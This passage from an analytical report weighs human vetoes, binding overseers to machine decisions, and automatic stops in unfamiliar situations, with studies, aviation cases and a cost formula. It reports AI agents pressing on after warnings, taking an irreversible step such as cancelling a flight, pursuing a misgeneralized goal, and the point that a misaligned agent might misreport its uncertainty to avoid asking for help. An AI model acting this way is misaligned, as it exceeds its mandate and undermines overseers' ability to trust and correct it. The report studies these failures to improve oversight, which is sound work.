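Petrov's situation also illustrates a separate argument for the veto, which is that stopping usually leaves more options open than acting. If he had been wrong to doubt the alert, a force built to retaliate after an attack could still have done so, but nobody could have recalled missiles launched on a false alert. When wrongly acting would do so much more harm than wrongly stopping, it makes sense to stop even if the machine is probably right.

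The harm from wrongly stopping an action is often closer to the harm from wrongly allowing it. A child-welfare screener who stops an investigation can start one after the next call, but the child may be in danger until then. When robotaxis stood still in San Francisco, waiting was part of the problem. The argument for a veto therefore applies best to actions that are hard to reverse and can safely wait.

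One argument for keeping the veto is that somebody should have to answer for a decision that affects people's lives. Having to answer for it might also improve the decision. Fogliato and colleagues cite Skitka and colleagues (2000), who found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable to others.

However, people can be held responsible for things they had no real chance to prevent. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control", and that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations. Overseers are especially at risk of this in new situations, where they may have had no way to know that the machine was wrong.

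### When the overseer sees only the machine's account

The main objection to this case is that many overseers do not judge independently of the machine. If everything a person knows about a situation comes from the machine, they will tend to accept its mistakes. This is a shared failure, in which the same cause misleads both. A screener who saw only the risk score could not have known that a 12 should have been an 18.

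Defenders of oversight mostly accept this. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. A stop button provides only the first. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need cues, such as valid outside benchmarks to compare with the machine's output and signs that current conditions differ from those in its training.

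Showing the overseer more of the machine's workings may not be enough. The Allegheny tool displayed only a score, without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have spotted the false zeros if the tool had displayed them, but might also have trusted the display, stopped checking the original records, and missed more children at risk. Separate access to the facts and practice in using them probably protected these screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is an open question whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

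Separate checking also takes time. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They could judge the work for themselves using the students' answers and a model solution, but they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses and looking for points it had wrongly awarded. Such approaches save time in familiar work, but in a new situation the AI may fail where it has always been reliable.

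Petrov's case partly answers the objection. Most of what he knew about the supposed attack came from the faulty system, but he could still reject its report because it contradicted an expectation he had formed independently of that system. So an overseer needs some knowledge that the machine's error hasn't affected, but not always a separate view of the situation.

Being able to observe the situation independently of the machine may also not be enough. Doctors in April 2020 could examine their patients directly, but they still didn't know how to treat a new disease. The Michigan nurses had a firmer basis for their complaint because they still knew how many alerts were normal. The case for the veto is therefore strongest when the overseer can check the machine against something the new situation hasn't changed.

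## The case for binding people to the machine's decision

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk at Simon Fraser University, Himmelreich (2026) argued that people who oversee AI should sometimes commit in advance to follow the machine, much as Odysseus binds himself in Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release.

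Himmelreich argues that when an AI advises and a person decides, the person often mistakes hard cases for easy ones. Seeing no need for help, they reject the AI's advice when it would do the most good. Himmelreich concludes that people who know they have this weakness should bind themselves to the AI's decision, and that if they don't, others may do it for them. The second conclusion is more contentious because a hospital, for example, could bind its doctors without their consent.

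Johannes Himmelreich's staff page at Syracuse University's Maxwell School lists earlier talks on the idea from July 2025 onwards, the first titled "Ulysses and the Models", but its selected publications include no paper on it. The argument is mainly about overrides, but someone who has promised to follow the machine has given up the veto too.

### Knowing when one is right

A less accurate person can improve a machine's decisions only by knowing when to overrule it. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* gives the example of an algorithm that is right 75% of the time and a person who is right 65% of the time. If they make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 42 of them. The algorithm will be right in about 26 of those cases and the person in about 16.

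Always following the algorithm gives 75 correct decisions, compared with 65 for always following the person. A person who overrode the algorithm in exactly the right 16 cases would get 91, but according to the article, it is hard if not impossible to know whether a given case is one of them.

The condition for a useful override is simple. Let q be the share of overrides in which the person is right. In a yes-or-no decision, one side of each disagreement must be right, so each override changes the expected number of correct decisions by

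q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Overrides therefore help only if q is above one half. A person who picks disagreements at random has a q of about 38% in this example, and makes things worse. (This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't.)

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, call the ability to judge one's own answers "metaknowledge". In their two main experiments, 902 participants sorted photographs of animals and everyday objects into ten categories. In one arrangement, participants could hand any photograph to an image-recognition program without seeing its answer. The sensible rule is to answer when certain and delegate when unsure. Participants tried to follow this rule and showed little bias against the AI, but they couldn't tell which photographs they would get wrong, so even teaching them the rule improved their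 results only slightly.

The reverse arrangement worked much better. When the program passed photographs to people, the combination was more accurate than the program alone, even if the people were not especially good at the task.

This supports Himmelreich's premise but only part of the conclusion, because the best results came from letting the machine choose who decides, which still left some decisions to people. More training for overseers may not solve the problem. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved metaknowledge, and other work suggesting that experts can have less of it than beginners.

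### Formulas and experts

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas for more than 70 years. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as academic success or reoffending. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were still more accurate in almost every case.

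One reason is that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and asked them whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula from that clinician's judgements alone, estimating how much weight they gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it weighted the scales the same way every time.

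*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and behaviour, is the largest comparison of this kind. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl found nothing obvious that the eight exceptions had in common. They attributed these exceptions to chance and to clinicians having information that the formula lacked.

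That last explanation leaves some room for the veto, since it resembles the case of the man with the broken leg. In the 65 ties, binding people to the formula would not have made the predictions more accurate, though a tie is a good reason to use the formula if it is cheaper. These studies also mostly compared a formula with an expert working separately. An overseer sees the machine's answer and can choose when to depart from it, so the more relevant evidence comes from people who had that choice.

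### When professionals overrule a score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After a company adopted the test, its new employees stayed about 15% longer in the job. But managers who often hired yellow applicants while green ones were available had employees who left sooner than those hired by managers who mostly followed the test.

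If these managers had been acting on something useful they saw in interviews, their exceptions should have led to better hires. A manager might reasonably care about more than how long people stay, but the researchers found no sign that the people hired as exceptions made up for shorter stays by being more productive.

Judges' bail decisions are harder to assess because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more defendants than others, to get around this. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

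The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to dramatic events. Binding every judge would lose what these few contribute. A court could let only the good judges override the algorithm, since it can compare their decisions with what happened in hundreds of similar cases. It is much harder to pick out the people who would do well in a situation that has never occurred, because their record comes from other situations.

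Poor overrides also don't automatically justify giving the machine the final say. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews similar evidence and concludes that oversight is unlikely to protect people from harmful algorithms, even where officials may override them and receive explanations of their output. Green proposes that agencies should first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all. If neither the machine nor its overseer is reliable, that seems a better response than binding the overseer to the machine's decision.

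### People and AI together

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) states that people helped by an algorithm typically do worse than the algorithm alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second difference was modest, about 0.23 standard deviations.

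The average includes opposite effects. Combining the AI and the person tended to lower performance when the AI alone was better, and to raise it when the person alone was better. The case for binding therefore depends on knowing which is better at the task, and in a situation new to both, there may be no record to show this. The experiments also used AI systems that are now old, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

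Later research gives more detail on why combinations of people and AI fail. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, so they counted agreement as separate confirmation even when the same smudge on an X-ray could have misled both. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a human or the AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

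But the way the AI gives its advice also affects the result. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports two experiments in which a program learned what kind of support to give a person and when, instead of always giving a recommendation with an explanation. People with this adaptive support made more accurate decisions than people who always got the recommendation. In many cases they also did better than either a person or the AI alone. So the losses in earlier experiments may be partly due to bad ways of giving advice, which designers could fix without taking the decision away from people.

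Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a simpler task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, beside a list of which of the answer's five parts were correct. The mark was always wrong, and the list made it easy to work out the right one, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

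When the mark was too low, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI group's error was 22% larger. When the mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference. Monash University's title, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad. The teachers also rated the AI lower than the colleague for ability, fairness and responsibility.

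Teachers who thought the AI was more able tended to change its harsh marks less. Their confidence in the AI may explain why they deferred to it, but they rated it only after marking, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done. Deference to harsh marks seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. These comparisons are uncertain because the estimates for some of the groups overlap.

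The experiment is evidence of weak oversight, but not evidence for binding. If the teachers had accepted the AI's mark, they would have been 3 points off every time. With the AI label they were off by 1.6 points in the harsh version and 1.8 in the lenient one, so their corrections removed between 40% and 50% of the error. However, the experiment could hardly have favoured the machine, since its mark was wrong by design.

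It also shows the opposite of the fault Himmelreich describes. The Greek teachers relied too much on bad advice, while the radiologists relied too little on useful advice. Someone who is bad at telling good advice from bad can have both faults. A commitment to follow the machine ensures that people use its good advice, but it also makes them follow all of its bad advice. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the machine is right.

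### Two systems that give the machine priority

Aviation already has systems of this kind. TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system on airliners, tracks nearby aircraft and issues a command to climb or descend when a collision is near. If both aircraft have it, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other gets a command to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board,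 many of them children.

The controller couldn't see the TCAS commands, and German investigators found that the rules on what pilots should do were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, then made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command.

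This is probably the best real example of the Odysseus argument. A crew has only seconds to act, and TCAS has information that neither the crew nor the controller has, namely the command just given to the other aircraft's crew. Each crew's safety depends on the other complying, so both have to commit to complying before an emergency. But the crew at Überlingen overrode TCAS by descending instead of climbing. If they had refused to climb but levelled off, the Boeing would probably have passed below them. The accident is therefore better evidence against letting people substitute their own manoeuvre than against letting them stop the machine's.

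The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16s in 2014, takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. To avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up hard, then returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn and was diving towards the ground faster than sound.

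Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, had credited it with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots by early 2019. Counts from the early 2020s exceed ten aircraft.

Pilots can still cancel the recovery. The designers ranked avoiding the ground third among their goals, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They made the system wait until almost the last moment, when a pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up, so that it interrupts fewer intentional low passes.

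So even this system leaves the human a veto, but it can act without permission, which an unconscious pilot couldn't give. This is weaker binding than Himmelreich proposes, and it gets most of the benefit in cases where the pilot can't judge anything.

### Evidence from familiar ground

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cases the machine was built for, even when those cases were unfamiliar to the person. Companies used the hiring test on the kind of applicants it was meant to sort, and the bail algorithm assessed ordinary defendants. Fügener and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet, the same collection the program was trained on. A near collision may be new to a pilot, but TCAS engineers worked out its geometry long in advance.

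Adding a few unfamiliar cases to such a study would hardly change its result. Suppose that letting people override the machine loses 5 correct decisions per 100 ordinary cases and gains 20 per 100 unfamiliar ones, and that 1 case in 100 is unfamiliar. Over 10,000 cases, overrides would lose 495 correct decisions and gain 20. A researcher who looked only at the total would rightly conclude that people should generally stop overriding the machine, but would miss that they should continue to do so in unfamiliar cases. Mistakes in those cases may also do the most harm.

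The consistency that makes formulas accurate can become a weakness when conditions change. Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians by treating the same evidence the same way every time. The sepsis model at Michigan was just as consistent in April 2020, when a fever no longer meant what it had before, so any error it made about COVID-19 patients would have been repeated from one patient to the next. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for replacing judgement with an algorithm include a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. A situation new to everyone fails the first by definition and may well fail the second.

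Himmelreich's claim about people probably applies to new situations too. If people mistake hard cases for easy ones in ordinary work, they may do so even more when a case only looks familiar. But people's poor judgment doesn't justify following the machine unless the machine judges better. It may, even far from its training data, but none of these studies measured that. Odysseus could safely have himself tied up because he had already chosen the course and knew it was good for that stretch of sea. If an unexpected rock had appeared, his crew couldn't have heard him shout a warning because they had wax in their ears.

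A more modest proposal is to follow the machine except when it is operating outside its domain. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends something like this, with checkpoints at which people reconsider and can step in if evidence emerges that the AI is mistaken or outside its domain. This keeps the benefits of commitment in ordinary cases, but somebody still has to recognise when a case is not ordinary. An overseer who decides this on the spot may mistake an unfamiliar case for a familiar one, which is close to the error the commitment was supposed to prevent. The TCAS rule mostly avoids this problem by stating its exception in advance, and pilots know what it means to endanger an aircraft. Such an exception is much harder to write for a situation nobody has foreseen.

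## The case for stopping automatically when a situation is unfamiliar

If neither the machine nor its overseer is reliable in a new situation, one response is to have the system detect that the situation is unfamiliar, then switch to a fallback its designers chose beforehand or ask for help. People still make the important judgement, but mostly in advance, when there is no emergency.

Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, defends a version of this view in a research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. One example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Training it with vases would fix this case, but not the next unexpected object. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues more generally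 that if some condition held throughout training, safe behaviour in training fits "be safe" as well as it fits "be safe while the condition holds, and dangerous otherwise".

Plaut thinks agents should recognise when they are uncertain or out of distribution and ask a person, doing nothing or following a safe routine until the answer comes. Plaut prefers this to constant human supervision because there are too few people, and they are too slow, to check every action. A second AI acting as supervisor could make the same kind of mistake as the first. The open research questions are how to detect uncertain or unfamiliar situations and how the agent should act after detecting one.

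### Detecting unfamiliarity with a threshold

One of the simplest detectors uses the model's own confidence. For an agent in a video game, it works like this:

1. The model gives each possible move a probability, for example 0.90 for running right, 0.07 for jumping and 0.03 for running left.
2. The detector takes the highest of these, here 0.90.
3. It compares this number with a threshold that the designers fixed in advance, say 0.60.
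4. If the number is above the threshold, the agent makes its move. If it is below, the agent stops or asks for help.

If a system stops whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, a higher threshold catches more unfamiliar situations but also causes more needless stops in familiar ones. Confidence is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a model can be very confident in a situation unlike any in its training, just as a person's hunch can feel right when it is wrong.

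Another method is to store earlier situations as lists of numbers, find the one nearest to the new situation, and stop the system if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. This works only if situations with similar numbers really are similar. In Plaut's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, a detector that compared only sizes would wrongly treat the two as alike. The fevers of April 2020 pose the same problem.

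### How well detection works for agents

In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it and carried on skilfully to the end, because they had learned to go right.

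In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help. This consistently improved its results, but the detectors that used the agent's internal state triggered a request only after the agent had made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so detectors that relied on it could not pick up that the coin had moved.

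Plaut describes a follow-up study that compared more detectors. The two best were the confidence threshold and a rule that asked for help with the same probability at every step, regardless of the situation. An agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer, so under this rule it is more likely to ask eventually. Some more sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. CoinRun was also an easy test for the fixed-probability rule, because running to the wrong place does no harm there. An agent with a dangerous mistaken goal might do damage before asking for help.

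Confidence seems to be a better guide in language models, at least on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, answers given a probability of 90% were not right 90% of the time, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right. Designers can therefore use a confidence threshold if they set it from test results instead of treating the model's probability as the actual chance that an answer is right.

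Another problem is that language models working as agents often carry on after a warning. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. One task in each pair contained a reason to stop, such as missing information, conflicting records or a broken tool. An agent that always acted or always refused would get no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59% of the tasks they should not have done.

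In some tasks, the reason to stop came up only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had received the warning in a tool's output and went ahead anyway, so better detection of unusual inputs might not have helped. Models newer than those tested won't necessarily do better. Later Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. The test is also weak evidence about truly new situations, because conflicting records and broken tools are everyday problems.

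Plain instructions can make agents more cautious. In another experiment that Plaut describes, researchers told 12 models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Over 144 tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a general reminder to be careful would work as well.

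### A theorem about asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this idea mathematically. An agent faces a series of T situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Some mistakes are irreparable, so the agent can't safely learn by trial and error. If μ₁ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at the first step, μ₂ the chance at the second step given that the first went well, and so on, then the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

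μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's "regret" is this chance for the mentor minus the same chance for the agent.

According to the first result, if the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of situations as the number of steps T grows, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. There can be so many kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them, and the answers it gets may not help with the rest. It then has to guess, and even small risks add up over enough steps.

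The second result is positive, but it needs two main assumptions. One is "local generalization", which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The other is that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn from examples if mistakes were harmless. (In technical terms, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated.)

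The algorithm has two parts. The first chooses an action using a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor at random from time to time and lowers the weight of policies that would have answered differently, which makes mistakes rare. Before the agent acts, the second part finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. This limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation.

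As the number of steps, T, grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero, though this can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also do their task well. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, in part because it needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

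### When the helper is also out of distribution

The theorem assumes that the mentor has a fixed policy that covers every situation, always answers when asked, and meets the two conditions above, but not that the mentor is optimal or even safe. It guarantees only that the agent will eventually avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor would. For example, a mentor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and an agent with zero regret would have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

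A mentor's good record in ordinary cases is not enough, because the agent asks only about situations unlike those it has asked about before, apart from its random checks. If those situations are also new to the mentor, the agent gets most of its answers where the mentor is least reliable. A sepsis program that worked this way in April 2020 would have asked doctors about COVID-19 patients. It would then have applied each answer to similar patients, so one mistake could have affected many people.

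The theorem's assumptions may also fail in such a situation. Doctors changed their minds about COVID-19 as they learned more, so they had no fixed policy. A mentor who is guessing may violate local generalization by giving two nearly identical patients different answers, one much more dangerous than the other.

But the mentor only has to give a safe answer, not solve the problem. The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house would have been a good mentor at that moment, even though he didn't know where the fire was. If a safe fallback is known in advance, however, the machine can use it without asking anyone. Plaut reports a second theorem, proved with Sarah Liaw in 2026, for an agent with such a fallback but no mentor. The agent tries acting only in situations fairly close to its training and otherwise uses the fallback. In the long run, it does nearly as well as the best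 possible policy. The theorem assumes that the fallback is always available and harmless, that payoffs never drop suddenly between similar situations, and that new situations keep coming from the same distribution. A crisis that begins partway through would break the last assumption.

Experiments on asking for help usually provide a competent helper. In CoinRun, the helper was an agent trained on levels where the coin had moved. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured key facts in programming and database tasks and let agents ask a simulated person, who supplied a missing fact whenever a question targeted it. Success rates still fell from 75–89% with full information to 4–24%, mainly because the agents didn't ask the right questions. Training improved one model's questions and its success rate. These experiments don't show what happens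 when the helper is also guessing.

### Letting either side stop an action

An automatic stop can be combined with a human veto, so that either one can block an action. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 proposed actions are harmful, and the overseer stops 70% of the harmful actions and 30% of the sound ones. Suppose an automatic detector stops 60% of the harmful actions and 20% of the sound ones, and its errors are independent of the overseer's.

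| | Harmful actions that go ahead (of 10) | Sound actions stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the overseer can stop** | 3 | 27 |
| **Only the detector can stop** | 4 | 18 |
| **Either can stop** | 1.2 | 39.6 |

Using the detector with the overseer prevents 1.8 more harmful actions than the overseer alone but causes 12.6 more needless stops, or seven for each harm prevented. That may be a good trade if the harm is a death, but not if it is a badly worded email. The trade can be much worse if the overseer's and detector's errors aren't independent. If the detector misses every harmful action that the overseer misses, 3 harmful actions still go ahead, and the detector prevents no further harm and may add needless stops.

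The example also overstates how useful the detector is, because an action can be harmless even when the situation is unfamiliar. In a situation that is new in every way, a perfect detector would stop all 100 actions. The outcome would then depend entirely on the fallback, and the overseer's approval would make no difference. Designers could let the overseer cancel the automatic stop, but the system would then again rely on a person who may not understand the situation.

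### Bad fallbacks and too many stops

Some processes have no safe fallback, as the burning oil tank and the robotaxis in San Francisco showed. For AI agents, the timing of the stop also matters. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping at that point left the user without a flight. To prevent this, a detector would have had to stop the agent before its first irreversible step.

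An agent can also do something between carrying on and stopping completely. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller to choose among asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. The controller picks the option with the highest value of

chance of success − λ × cost of the interaction − η × chance of an unauthorised irreversible action

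where λ and η are weights that the designers set. The controller brought modest gains, and these depended on how often it intervened. The most reliable of five rules for limiting it returned control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller had chosen the same kind of option three times in a row.

The approach also depends on the agent's cooperation. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one with goals its designers didn't intend, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. The proposal is meant for training agents to be cautious, not for catching those that already have bad goals.

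Even a good detector may stop the system so often that people switch it off. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also stops the system in 2% of familiar situations. In 10,000 situations, it would cause 9 justified stops and about 200 needless ones, and people would learn that almost all stops are needless. Users of AI agents already run into this problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, lists both asking for help too rarely and asking too often.

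People may feel the most pressure to disable automatic stops in a crisis, when many situations become unfamiliar at once and they have the least time to deal with each stop. The Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts at such a time, and people could likewise disable automatic stops in the unfamiliar situations they are meant for.

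## How to calculate whether a veto adds safety

The formula below is this report's own simple model for weighing the harm that a veto prevents against the harm that it causes.

### Harm prevented and harm caused

Suppose a machine proposes an action, and the overseer either stops it or lets it go ahead. The model uses seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the machine's action is harmful.
- d is the hit rate, the share of harmful actions that the overseer vetoes.
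- f is the false-veto rate, the share of sound actions that the overseer vetoes.
- H is the harm if a harmful action goes ahead.
- B is the cost of the fallback when the machine was wrong.
- G is the cost of the fallback when the machine was right, including the lost benefit of the sound action.
- c is the cost of having the veto at all, such as the overseer's salary and the time each action spends waiting for approval.

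For a robotaxi at a dark traffic light, B is the loss from standing still when crossing would have caused a crash, and G is the loss from standing still when the car could have crossed safely.

Without a veto, the expected harm is p·H. With one, a harmful action costs B if the overseer stops it and H if not, while a sound action costs G if the overseer stops it and nothing otherwise. The expected harm is then

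p·[d·B + (1 − d)·H] + (1 − p)·f·G + c

Subtracting this from p·H gives the value of the veto:

V = p·d·(H − B) − (1 − p)·f·G − c

The first term is the harm that correct vetoes prevent, and the second is the harm that needless ones cause. The veto adds safety if V is above zero. If B is larger than H, even a correct veto makes things worse.

The model treats all harmful actions as equally bad, so it overstates the safety added by an overseer who catches small errors and misses large ones. It also covers only one action at a time and leaves out any effect the veto has on how carefully people design the machine.

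### Four cases

The numbers in these cases are invented. In all of them, H is 100, c is 0, and the loss from the fallback is the same whether the machine was right or wrong.

| | p | d | f | B and G | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar ground** | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.66 |
| **Unfamiliar ground, weakened overseer** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5 | 6.4 |
| **Same overseer, costly fallback** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 80 | −17.6 |
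| **Unfamiliar ground, stopping every time** | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

In the second case, correct vetoes prevent 0.2 × 0.4 × 95 = 7.6 units of harm per action, and needless vetoes cause 0.8 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.2 units.

The veto is worth almost ten times as much in the second case as in the first because harmful actions are 20 times as common. This is true even though the overseer catches errors at half the rate and is 15 times as likely to stop a sound action. Evidence that overseers get worse on unfamiliar ground therefore doesn't show that a veto has become less valuable, because the machine may get worse faster. The veto does remove a smaller share of the expected harm in the second case, 32% instead of 66%.

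The running cost, c, matters more in familiar territory, where any value above 0.66 would cancel the benefit. In the second case, c would have to exceed 6.4.

In the third case, a correct veto saves only 20 and a needless one costs 80, and four in five actions are sound. When c is 0, a veto adds safety only if

d / f > (1 − p)·G / [p·(H − B)]

The right-hand side is 16 here, so the overseer would have to be more than 16 times as likely to stop a harmful action as a sound one. This overseer is only 1.33 times as likely.

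In the fourth case, the system stops every action without using an overseer's judgement, as a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would, and the result is more than twice as good as the weakened overseer's. The veto in the second case is therefore better than no veto but worse than an automatic stop. With the costly fallback, however, stopping every action gives −60, and the best choice is to let the machine carry on.

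### How much of the value comes from judgement

An overseer who can't tell harmful actions from sound ones stops both equally often, so d equals f. With c at 0, the formula becomes

V = d·[p·(H − B) − (1 − p)·G]

The part in square brackets is the value of always stopping. When d equals f, the overseer gets a fraction d of that value, whether it is a gain or a loss. Always stopping would capture all of a gain, and never stopping would avoid a loss. The veto therefore never beats the better of those two policies, and any running cost makes it worse.

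For other overseers, the formula splits into what they would achieve by stopping actions at random and what their judgement adds:

V = f·[p·(H − B) − (1 − p)·G] + (d − f)·p·(H − B)

In the second case this is 4.5 + 1.9, so stopping 30% of actions at random would provide about 70% of the veto's value. In the third case it is −18 + 0.4, so the overseer's judgement helps a little, but far too little to offset the 18 lost by stopping actions regardless of what they are.

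Weak judgement is most useful when the two fixed rules, always stopping and never stopping, are about equally good. If p is 0.2 and the loss from using the fallback is 20, both rules have a value of 0 and the weakened overseer has a value of 1.6. This overseer beats both rules only if the fallback loss is between about 18 and 25. An overseer who kept the 80% hit rate and 2% false-veto rate from familiar ground would beat both at any loss between about 5 and 91. As judgement gets worse, a fixed rule beats the veto in more situations, including many where the veto is still better than no veto.

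### Shared failure

The examples so far use a fixed hit rate. In practice, the hit rate may be lowest when the machine makes the most mistakes, because situations that are hard for the machine may also be hard for the human.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older model of software failures to AI systems that write code and check it. The chance that an error occurs and also gets past the checker is

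(average error rate) × (average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checker misses a larger share of errors in the situations where the first system errs more. It is zero if the two rates are unrelated.

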